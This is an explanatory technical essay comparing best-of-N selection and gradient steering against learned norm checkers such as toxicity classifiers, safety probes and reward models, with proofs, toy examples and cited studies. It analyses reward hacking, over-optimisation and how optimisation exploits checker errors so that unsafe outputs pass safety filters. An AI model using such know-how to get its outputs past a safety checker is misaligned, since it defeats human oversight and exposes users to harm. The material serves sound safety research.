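# Risks of steering generation by differentiating through a learned norm checker

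## A learned norm checker and two ways to use it

A learned norm checker is a machine-learning model that scores how well an output, such as a chatbot's reply or a generated image, complies with a norm. "Norm" here means a rule of conduct, such as "no insults" or "no instructions for making weapons", not the length of a vector. Developers collect examples, label them, and fit a model to reproduce the labels, instead of writing the scoring formula by hand.

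A checker can steer another model, the generator, in two ways. In selection, or query-only use, an operator lets the generator produce several outputs and keeps those that score well, which requires only the scores. In gradient steering, the operator differentiates the score, meaning they compute how it would change under every small alteration of the output, and then alters the output in the direction that raises the score. Gradient steering extracts far more information from each run of the checker, and the worry is that some of this information concerns the checker's mistakes.

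### How developers train a checker

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. To create training data, Jigsaw had three to ten crowdworkers rate each comment. If six of ten called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. The model learned to predict these labels from the text alone, and its training set eventually reached 38 million records.

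Safety classifiers do a similar job beside a deployed chatbot. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate classifiers that look for misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If they flag a request, a less capable model answers it. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company trains such classifiers. Staff write rules in ordinary language for what the chatbot may and may not help with, and the classifiers are trained on synthetic examples built from those rules. The first stage of the newer system is a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations (the internal numbers it computes while producing its next word).

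*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each training example has a label ℓ, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request, and the probe outputs a probability q that the request is an attack. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the loss −ℓ·log q − (1−ℓ)·log(1−q), summed over the examples. The loss on an example is small when q is near the label and grows without limit as q approaches the opposite label.

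A preference reward model learns from comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, and train it to model the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reply that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would fit the data equally well, so no particular score marks a reply as acceptable.

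### Why the score is a proxy

All these models learn to predict labels, which stand in for what the developers care about. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that tracks the real target only under some conditions.

Part of the gap comes from the labelling. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. They cite a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using human judgements of flat images. It learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked like grasping on the screen. Machine labelling is imprecise too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier trained on more than 1.19 million samples, many of them labelled by a vote among several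 language models. Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples was enough to change the verdict on borderline cases.

Another part of the gap comes from accidental patterns in the data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that a standard test for reward models presented every correct mathematics answer in one typographic format and every wrong answer in another. When they swapped the formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

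Such errors stay hidden as long as the test data resemble the training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a text-analysis competition, reports a trained safety classifier that scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on a test set with a different distribution. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

Steering itself creates a shift of this kind because it is meant to change the generator's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, calls the resulting mismatch the reward-model generalisation gap, which is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the outputs that people compared and how well it does so on the outputs that optimisation produces. A checker's validation accuracy measures only the first. How informative that accuracy is after steering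 depends on how far the outputs have moved, and selection and gradient steering can move them very differently.

### One draft reply, two procedures

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot why a refund has not arrived. The chatbot drafts the reply "You entered the wrong account number, which most people manage to get right." A checker for the rule "do not demean the customer" scores this reply 0.4, where 1 is full compliance.

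The draft was one of many possible replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply x gives the probability of the whole reply, p(x). The base distribution is made up of these probabilities before any steering, and the base model is the unsteered generator. The model generates a reply by drawing from its distribution, so a second draw will usually give a different reply.

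Selection uses this. The operator draws three more replies, the checker scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the operator either keeps the best (called best-of-N, where N is the number of draws) or discards everything below a threshold. The base model generates every candidate without any influence from the checker.

In gradient steering, the operator keeps the draft that scored 0.4 and computes which small change would raise its score fastest. The draft has to be a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. The gradient gives the slope of the score with respect to each number. Suppose the draft has two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4). Changing the numbers by small amounts δ₁ and δ₂ raises the score by about 0.3·δ₁ + 0.4·δ₂. Among all changes of length 0.1, the one that points along the gradient raises the score most, by about 0.05, to about 0.45. Changing only the first number by 0.1 raises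 it by about 0.03. These estimates hold only near the current draft, so the operator takes a short step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Backpropagation makes this calculation practical for real drafts, which involve thousands of numbers. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the whole from the slopes of the parts, working backwards from the output. Training uses backpropagation to find the slope of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Steering keeps those weights fixed and continues the backward pass down to the input. This gives every slope at once and takes only a few times as much computation as the score itself. Someone with access only to scores could estimate the slopes by nudging each number separately, but with 4,096 numbers this takes 4,097 queries for a single step.

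Selection therefore needs a generator that can produce several candidates and a checker that returns scores. The checker can be a web service, a physics simulation or a panel of people. Perspective API returns scores and its weights are private, so outsiders could use it for selection but could not backpropagate through it. Gradient steering needs the checker's weights, which anyone can download for Qwen3Guard. It also needs a continuous input, and text is a poor fit because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Methods for text instead change the generator's activations, or treat word choices as adjustable mixtures and convert these back to words at the end. Image generators already work with continuous numbers.

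### The tilted distribution

Raising the score cannot be the whole aim, or the ideal generator would repeat the single highest-scoring string forever. The usual way to write down the aim is the tilted distribution:

p_λ(x) = p(x)·exp(λ·r(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the base probability of an output, r(x) is its score, and λ is the guidance strength, which sets how much the score affects the output's probability. Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0, every output keeps its base probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the chatbot has only four possible replies to the refund question.

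| Reply | Score | Base probability | Tilted, λ = 5 | Tilted, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You entered the wrong account number, which most people manage to get right." | 0.4 | 50% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| "The account number was wrong. Check it next time." | 0.6 | 30% | 26.9% | 1.0% |
| "The account number did not match. Send us the right one and we will pay today." | 0.8 | 15% | 36.5% | 28.6% |
| "Thank you for reaching out! We value your patience." | 0.9 | 5% | 20.1% | 70.4% |

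A moderate tilt favours the reply that is both polite and useful, but a strong tilt favours the pleasantry, which breaks no rule but gives the customer no information.

How far a steered distribution q has moved from the base is measurable with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x))

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when q often produces what p almost never would. In the example it is 0.39 at λ = 5. The tilted distribution has a precise claim to be the right compromise: among all distributions q, it maximises the expected score minus KL(q‖p)/λ. The proof is one line of algebra. Substituting the definition of p_λ turns that quantity into

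(log Z)/λ − KL(q‖p_λ)/λ

The first term does not depend on q, and the second lowers the objective unless q equals p_λ. With λ = 5, the base distribution achieves 0.545 on this objective and the tilted distribution achieves 0.622. A chatbot that always sends the top-scoring pleasantry achieves only 0.301, because the penalty for moving so far from the base exceeds the gain in score.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a tutorial on steering generators, treat score-only and gradient methods alike as approximations to this one target (they write α for 1/λ). Selection gets there by drawing many outputs from the base model and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(λ·r(x)). As the number of draws grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution. Best-of-N is a blunter relative. The gradient route,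 for continuous outputs, starts from the slope of the log-probability:

∇log p_λ(x) = ∇log p(x) + λ·∇r(x)

The unknown Z has dropped out, so a sampler that already moves towards probable outputs needs only an extra push of λ times the checker's gradient. In practice, the sampler applies this push before the output is finished, so the push should use a forecast of the final score. Uehara and colleagues list the lack of an exact forecast among the main practical obstacles. They also point out that the methods can be combined, using gradients to propose candidates and then a more accurate, non-differentiable checker to choose among them.

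The methods are not equally safe, even though they share a target. Suppose the checker mistakenly gives a garbled string a perfect 1.0, and the base model would produce that string once in a trillion replies. If scores lie between 0 and 1, exact tilting multiplies any probability by at most e^λ. At λ = 5 that is about 148, so the string stays rarer than one in six billion. At λ = 20 the bound weakens to about one in 2,000. A gradient method keeps this limit only to the extent that it gets the ∇log p(x) term right, and a method that follows only the score's gradient has no such limit.

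### Steering and training

Steering happens while the generator is producing an output and doesn't change its weights. Developers can also train the generator against the checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Casper and colleagues describe it, they collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the generator's weights so that its outputs score higher on average. For the last step, Liu and colleagues again give the objective as expected score minus a KL penalty, with the pre-existing model as the base, so training and steering formally have the same goal. Training is done once and its result is fixed in the weights, while steering takes extra computation for every output but lets an operator change λ or swap the checker quickly.

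Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms follow the gradient of the generator's probabilities with respect to its own weights. They treat the checker's score as a plain number and never differentiate through the checker. The finding that such training over-optimises a reward model (pushes the score up while true quality falls) is therefore evidence about hard optimisation of a proxy, and weaker evidence about what the checker's own gradient adds. Anthropic also uses scores from its deployed classifiers to block or reroute requests. It lists building classifier signals directly into generation as a direction for future research.

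### Three risks

Adversarial exploitation means raising the score through the checker's errors without making the output more compliant. An off-manifold output lies outside the region where natural data or the model's ordinary activations are found. Loss of fluency or helpfulness means the steered reply reads worse or answers less of the question than the unsteered one.

Each can occur without the others. The refund reply could still be sneering, in a polite idiom that the raters never labelled, and yet be fluent, ordinary and informative. A push could drive the chatbot's activations far outside their usual range and still produce a courteous, correct answer. "We value your patience" complies with the rule and is the sort of sentence people write, but it leaves the customer without a refund.

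## Selecting outputs by score: guarantees and limits

Selection can only return something that the base model wrote, so an output that the base model almost never produces stays rare after selection, however bad the checker is. This guarantee is much weaker for ordinary outputs that break the rule, and selection can make those far more common.

### Rejection sampling, best-of-N and stepwise resampling

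In rejection sampling, the operator draws a draft x from the base model, accepts it with a probability c(x) that depends on its score, and draws again after a rejection. The simplest rule accepts every draft above a threshold and none below it. Whatever the rule, the procedure returns x with probability

q(x) = p(x)·c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability over the base model's drafts. If scores never exceed 1, setting c(x) = exp(λ·(r(x) − 1)) makes q exactly the tilted distribution. In the refund example with λ = 5, the operator accepts 15% of drafts and needs 6.6 of them on average. With λ = 20 the average is 104. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that the number of drafts can grow exponentially with the guidance strength, which is why few people sample from the tilted distribution this way.

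Best-of-N instead draws a fixed number, N, of independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the result. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's drafts that score no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the share that score strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns x with probability F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N. This is the probability that every draft scores no higher than x and at least one is x. The useful refund reply, which scored 0.8, has F = 0.95 and F⁻ = 0.80, so with N = 4 its probability rises from 15% to 40%.

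Stepwise resampling applies the same idea to unfinished outputs. The operator generates several continuations of a reply, pauses after a block of words, scores the partial drafts and continues only from the strong ones. Blockwise best-of-N keeps only the top continuation at each pause. Particle methods, which also exist for image generators, keep a population of drafts and copy each in proportion to exp(λ × score). Beirami and colleagues report that the blockwise version generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and drift with a tenth as many draws. But the checker has to score unfinished replies, which is difficult because a draft such as "You entered the wrong account number" could continue with an apology or an insult.

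### Why selected outputs stay natural

Let S be any set of outputs, for example all gibberish, and let p(S) be the probability that a single draft from the base model falls in S. Best-of-N can return a member of S only if at least one of the N drafts is in S. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Each draft falls in S with probability p(S), so

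q(S) ≤ N·p(S).

The proof assumes nothing about the checker, so the bound holds even if the checker gives gibberish its highest score or an adversary built it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same fact as a step in its proofs, stated as a limit of N on the ratio between the two distributions.

Suppose the base model produces gibberish once in a billion drafts. With N = 64, best-of-N returns gibberish at most 64 times in a billion, even if the checker gives it the highest possible score. Now suppose the base model also writes a particular excellent reply once in 10,000 drafts. The chance that this reply appears among 64 drafts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^64, or about 0.6%. The 64-fold limit that keeps gibberish rare therefore also keeps most excellent replies rare if the base model seldom writes them.

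Rejection sampling has a similar cap. Since c(x) is at most 1, no output can become more than 1/Z times as likely, and 1/Z is also the average number of drafts the operator must draw. In both procedures, then, moving further from the base model takes proportionally more computation. Stepwise resampling weakens this limit considerably. If the operator keeps the best of M continuations at each of T pauses, each block can become up to M times as likely, and the whole output up to M^T times. Keeping the best of four at each of ten pauses takes about as much writing as four full replies, but it can make an output up to 4^10 times as likely, just over a million. Gibberish that began at one in a billion could then reach one in a thousand, if the checker preferred it at every pause.

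KL divergence gives a summary of the total drift. For best-of-N it is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula comes from ranking the drafts by score. Let u be the fraction of base drafts that score below a given draft. For a single draft, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N drafts, its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, ln N + (N − 1)·E[ln u], where E[ln u] = −1/N for the best draft. The bound is 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000, so drift grows slowly with N.

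Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long quoted as an exact value, is only an upper bound. The gap can be large when the base model often produces the same output. A model with two equally likely outputs can never drift by more than ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the N drafts are unlikely to include duplicates, which is typical of long replies. For the four-reply chatbot at N = 4, the true value is 0.57 and the formula gives 0.64.

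The bounds so far limit how much more likely an output can become. Another bound limits how much worse filtering can make the model at predicting ordinary text. The standard measure is the loss per token, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of some real text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives the bound for a threshold filter that always accepts passing texts and accepts failing texts with a small probability ε. Since Z is at most 1, the filtered model gives every text at least ε times its original probability. Taking logarithms and dividing by the text's length of n tokens shows that the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. Even with ε at one in 100 million, the rise for a text of 500 tokens is at most 0.037, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for the paper's unfiltered model.

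Welbl and colleagues present this result as a warning about the metric. A text that fails the filter adds its penalty to the loss only once, and averaging spreads that penalty over all the text's tokens. A filter that flagged every text mentioning a female actor would satisfy the same bound. Its effect on the loss would look negligible, even though the model would almost never write about actresses.

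### Coverage

The excellent reply at one in 10,000 shows what selection lacks. To find it with even odds, the operator needs about 6,900 drafts, and to find it 95% of the time about 30,000. Coverage is the general name for how much probability the base model gives to good outputs. Huang and colleagues measure it by comparing the base distribution p with an ideal one, π*, through the coefficient

C = E[π*(x)/p(x)], averaged over outputs x drawn from π*.

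A large C means poor coverage. If π* is the base model restricted to its good outputs, which have total probability g, then C = 1/g. For the excellent reply, C is 10,000.

Even with a perfect checker, selection can require many drafts. Sriraman and Block construct cases where the checker is perfect and the ideal distribution makes some outputs M times as likely as the base model does. Any method that only draws samples and scores them then needs on the order of M drafts, up to logarithmic factors. With an imperfect checker, poor coverage also limits the quality that any such method can guarantee, however much computation it uses. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some combination of base model, checker and true quality, the shortfall from the ideal is at least a quarter of √C·ε, where ε is now the checker's root-mean-square error on the base model's drafts. Gradients could therefore help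 if they can reach good outputs without first drawing them from the base model.

### When more drafts make the reply worse

Multiplying a mistake's probability by up to N is harmless if the mistake occurs once in a billion drafts, but not if it occurs once in a hundred. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's ordinary drafts break the rule in a way the checker misses, and the checker scores them above all other drafts. Best-of-N then returns one of them 47% of the time at N = 64 and 99% of the time at N = 500. All of these replies could be fluent and typical of the base model, because the guarantee covers naturalness, while compliance with the rule depends on the checker.

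The refund example shows what usually happens. Suppose an ideal judge of usefulness would give the sneering reply 0.1, the curt one 0.5, the useful one 1.0 and the pleasantry 0.2. The checker's scores are unchanged.

| N | Useful reply | Pleasantry | Average checker score | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 40% | 19% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 47% | 26% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
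| 16 | 41% | 56% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The checker's score keeps rising as N increases, but usefulness peaks at N = 6, and by N = 64 the customer would be better off with an unselected draft. Selection alone causes this over-optimisation, without any use of gradients.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that the true quality of the selected response first improves and then drops as N, the number of candidate responses, grows.

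Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. True quality is hard to measure thousands of times, so they used an established reward model's scores in its place. They then trained much smaller reward models to serve as imperfect checkers, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by the established model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted. Each checker selected among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some checkers, the established model's scores rose and then fell as selection became stronger. When a checker disagreed with the established model throughout, making no selection at all worked best.

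They also prove that, under conditions that best-of-N satisfies, average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. They call this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which slightly overstates it, because the theorem allows four outcomes: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. An operator who has found a peak therefore need not look for a second one.

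Whether the fall occurs within a realistic budget seems to depend a lot on the checker. Huang and colleagues had the small language model Phi-3-Mini answer a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and used each of four reward models to select the best of 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model, at 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy fell 5.6% below that of an unselected answer. With the next it rose 4.1%, and with the two largest, even this very heavy selection produced large gains of 12.1% and 13.1%. The test covers only answers that can be marked right or wrong. It also uses a single N, so accuracy could have peaked at a smaller N with any of the four.

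Their theory explains the two forces at work. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

C/N + √N·ε.

The first term is the risk that no good draft has turned up yet, and it shrinks with N. The second is the risk of relying on the checker's mistakes, and its bound follows from the cap of N on q/p. The checker's average error on selected outputs is the average of (q/p) × error over base drafts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average of (q/p)². Since q/p never exceeds N, that average is at most N. With ε = 0.05, the average error on selected outputs could therefore be as high as 0.4 at N = 64, and could span the whole scale at N = 400. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N loses quality at this rate in some cases.

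### The tail of the checker's error

A validation set measures the checker's error on typical drafts. Best-of-N returns a draft from roughly the top 1/N of scores, so as N grows, the result depends on an ever smaller group of drafts in the upper tail of the distribution. The error measured on typical drafts may not show what a very high score means in that tail.

Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, a draft that scores 4 points above average is then 2 points above average in quality, and one that scores 6 above is 3 above. Harder selection therefore keeps helping, even though the score overstates quality by a growing amount. If the error instead has a much heavier tail, so that huge errors are far more common than huge differences in quality, an extreme score mostly indicates an extreme error, and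 the selected draft drifts back towards average quality as selection gets harder. If the largest errors fall on drafts that are worse than average, its quality drops below average.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this in a common arrangement with two learned models. A safety filter discards drafts that look unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Some unsafe drafts pass the filter, and whether one is selected depends on how their highest reward scores compare with those of the safe drafts. In a toy simulation, 1% of drafts were unsafe and passed the filter, while 39% were safe and passed. The reward model's errors were five times as widely spread on the unsafe drafts as on the safe ones. The unsafe share of accepted outputs rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192.

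They prove that high average accuracy does not prevent this problem, which can persist even when the share of unsafe drafts passing the filter and the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small. If one draft in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe draft, generating about 2,300 drafts gives a 90% chance of selecting such a draft.

The results with real models were more moderate. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, to judge which were truly unsafe. When the reward model Beaver ranked the responses, the rate of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same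 responses, filter and judge, the rate fell to 6.8%.

At N = 256, the difference between the two reward models came from cases where a safe response had passed the filter but an unsafe one was selected. This happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. In another 1.6% of cases with each model, only unsafe responses had passed the filter. The judge is itself a learned classifier, so it may have mislabeled some of these responses as unsafe. But the comparison changes only the reward model, and I find it the clearest evidence that ranking in the tail can determine whether the selected response is safe.

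Such errors also matter outside language. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot-control model on 60 simulated manipulation tasks with safety constraints, such as keeping clear of a human hand. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicted the results and scored them. The experimenters introduced controlled errors into this checker, which was not learned, either by adding noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

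Across all tasks and errors, going from 1 to 75 proposals still helped slightly. Safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, the figures at 75 proposals were 49.8% and 4.5%, so the errors removed about half of the gain in completion and most of the gain in safety. Some individual tasks got much worse with more proposals. On handing over a soda, for example, completion fell from 50% at 5 proposals to 10% at 75. The pooled result is a better guide to how often this happens, because Khattar and colleagues picked such tasks to illustrate the failure and each single-task figure is based on ten episodes.

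In their most informative test, they took a fixed set of saved decisions, discarded every proposal that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the highest-scoring one left. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that all of these actions were safe, so giving safety more weight would not have caught them.

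### A case for tuned best-of-N

Sriraman and Block think the theoretical case against best-of-N is overstated. Huang and colleagues had shown that, in general, best-of-N has a weaker guarantee than a more elaborate method, even with the ideal choice of N. They measured performance by the expected value of a numerical true reward. Sriraman and Block reply that such a reward may not exist for open-ended text, since people only ever compare pairs of responses. They instead measure the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the selected output to a fresh draft from the base model, with ties counting as half.

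Sriraman and Block measure the checker's error in the same terms, as the rate at which it misorders two random base drafts. The loss from trusting the checker is at most about N times this error, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. If the checker misorders one pair in 1,000, this bound is about 6 percentage points at N = 64. A second term again covers the risk that none of the N drafts is good enough. They prove that when N is chosen to balance the two terms, no other method that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a substantially better win rate.

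The two results are compatible because they count failures differently. The difficult cases for expected reward involve rare outputs whose true value is far from the checker's estimate. In a win rate, each of these counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy sentence. That is reasonable for style and general helpfulness, but unsuitable for some norms. A chatbot that phrases almost everything better than the base model but gives out weapon instructions once in 1,000 replies would have an excellent win rate.

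The result also depends on tuning, and Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N still over-optimises when N is too large. The theorem compares only methods that draw samples and use their scores, so it does not show whether best-of-N is better or worse than gradient steering.

### What soft selection and early stopping repair

In best-of-N sampling, a larger N gives more chances to find a good draft but also forces the operator to trust the checker at more extreme scores. Most fixes separate these two effects.

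Sriraman and Block propose the simplest rule, which draws N drafts and returns one at random from the top N/M. With N = 6,400 and M = 64, it picks at random from the best 100. Any one draft then has at most a 1-in-100 chance of being returned. If p(S) is the probability that a single draft falls in a set S, the union bound implies that the returned draft falls in S with probability at most 6,400·p(S)/100, or 64·p(S). With M fixed, drawing more drafts leaves the multiplier at 64 and only makes the estimate of the top group more precise. Jessica Taylor proposed the same form of rule in 2016, under the name "quantilizer", as a safer alternative to maximising an objective that might be wrong.

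Soft best-of-N picks one of N drafts at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), the same weights the tilted distribution uses. At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues show that average true quality rises with λ as long as true quality and score are positively correlated among the outputs selected at that λ, and peaks where the correlation reaches zero. In a simulation where the checker was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N passed about 50. They also describe best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of drafts at random and keeps the highest-scoring one. For evenly spread scores, it very closely approximates the tilted distribution, with only one setting to choose.

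Soft selection produced modest gains in the robot experiments. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion at 75 proposals from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With noisy positions, it raised completion only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single λ was best for every type of error, and a very small λ removed most of the benefit of selection.

Huang and colleagues' method, inference-time pessimism, gives no weight to drafts below a cutoff. Above it, the weight grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. This limits how much more likely any output can become, whatever the budget. With the weakest reward model in the mathematics test, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of no change. With the strongest, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-N's 13.1%. *From Curiosity to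 Caution* (2026) applies a related form of pessimism to the same mathematics benchmark and reports that accuracy keeps improving as N grows, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rises and then falls.

These methods limit how far selection concentrates on high-scoring drafts, but they can't identify which of those drafts are mistakes. When Wachi and colleagues added a similar cap to their filtered pipeline, it held the unsafe rate closer to its starting level under Beaver. But a cap makes selection worse when the highest scores are right. Under Skywork, whose top scores favoured safe responses, the capped method selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-N.

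One form of early stopping is to stop increasing N at the point where true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm for finding that point. It needs a one-time sample of outputs with true scores from people or from a stronger, more expensive model. The prompts in the sample have to resemble those the system will receive later. Huang and colleagues caution that it may be impossible to know the right N for each prompt.

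The other kind of early stopping saves computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the score for each draft generated. If the distribution of scores is known, the best policy is to stop at the first draft that scores at least τ, where τ is the score at which the expected improvement from one more draft equals the penalty. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.005, the expected improvement over τ is (1 − τ)²/2, so τ = 0.9 and the operator needs ten drafts on average. In practice the distribution differs between prompts, so the paper's algorithm estimates it while generating drafts. On two datasets of chatbot prompts, the algorithm reached the same reward-model score as best-of-N with 15–35% fewer drafts. Because it relies on the checker's score, it also stops when the checker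 wrongly gives a draft a high score.

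## Why following a gradient finds a checker's errors

Unlike selection, gradient steering can easily produce outputs that the base model would almost never write. The argument that it will tend to exploit the checker's mistakes has four premises:

1. Somewhere outside its training data, the checker gives high scores to outputs that don't deserve them.
2. When an output consists of thousands of numbers, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in score.
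3. The gradient points along exactly those changes.
4. Nothing in the score shows whether the content has improved.

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples for image classifiers, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that make the classifier get them wrong. Like norm checkers, image classifiers learn their scores from labelled examples, and anyone can see whether an altered image's content has changed.

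### High scores far from the training data

A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers. Almost all lists of that length look like television static. Training corrects a classifier's errors only on photographs, so its output on static is whatever the fitted formula happens to give.

A learned checker is often confident about inputs far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU networks, a very common type of classifier, almost always give high-confidence predictions on such inputs. These networks compute a function made of linear pieces. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, it eventually stays within one piece, where one class's lead over the others usually keeps growing.

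Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a classifier accepts. They started from random static and followed the gradient for a class such as "cat" until the classifier was more than 90% confident. After repeating this many times, they estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard classifier, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of a single class varied in about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another.

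Each run started from new random noise, which must account for some of the spread in the results. But each run also ended close to where it started, so images that the classifier confidently labels as cats seem to lie near almost any starting point.

### Ten thousand tiny changes

Suppose a checker multiplies each of an output's 10,000 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the operator may move each number up or down by 0.1.

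The gradient of this score is the list of weights. Following it means moving each number up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Each move adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so 10,000 moves raise it by 10.

If a coin flip decides the direction of each move instead, the gains and losses mostly cancel. The total change averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The best of 64 such random changes raises the score by about 0.24. Finding one that raises it by 1 would take roughly 10²³ tries. With the same weights and the same size of move, the gap widens as outputs get larger:

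| Numbers in the output | Gain from following the gradient | Standard deviation of a random change | Gain from the best of 64 random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.4 |

These figures don't predict how best-of-N performs in practice. A base model's drafts differ in wording and meaning, so their scores can vary far more than the scores of 64 randomly jittered copies.

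In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise mainly because many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the score. If the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m, moving each number by ε in the direction given by its weight changes the score by ε·m·n. This total grows with n, even if each move is too small to see. They tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Moving each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights raised the error rate to 99%.

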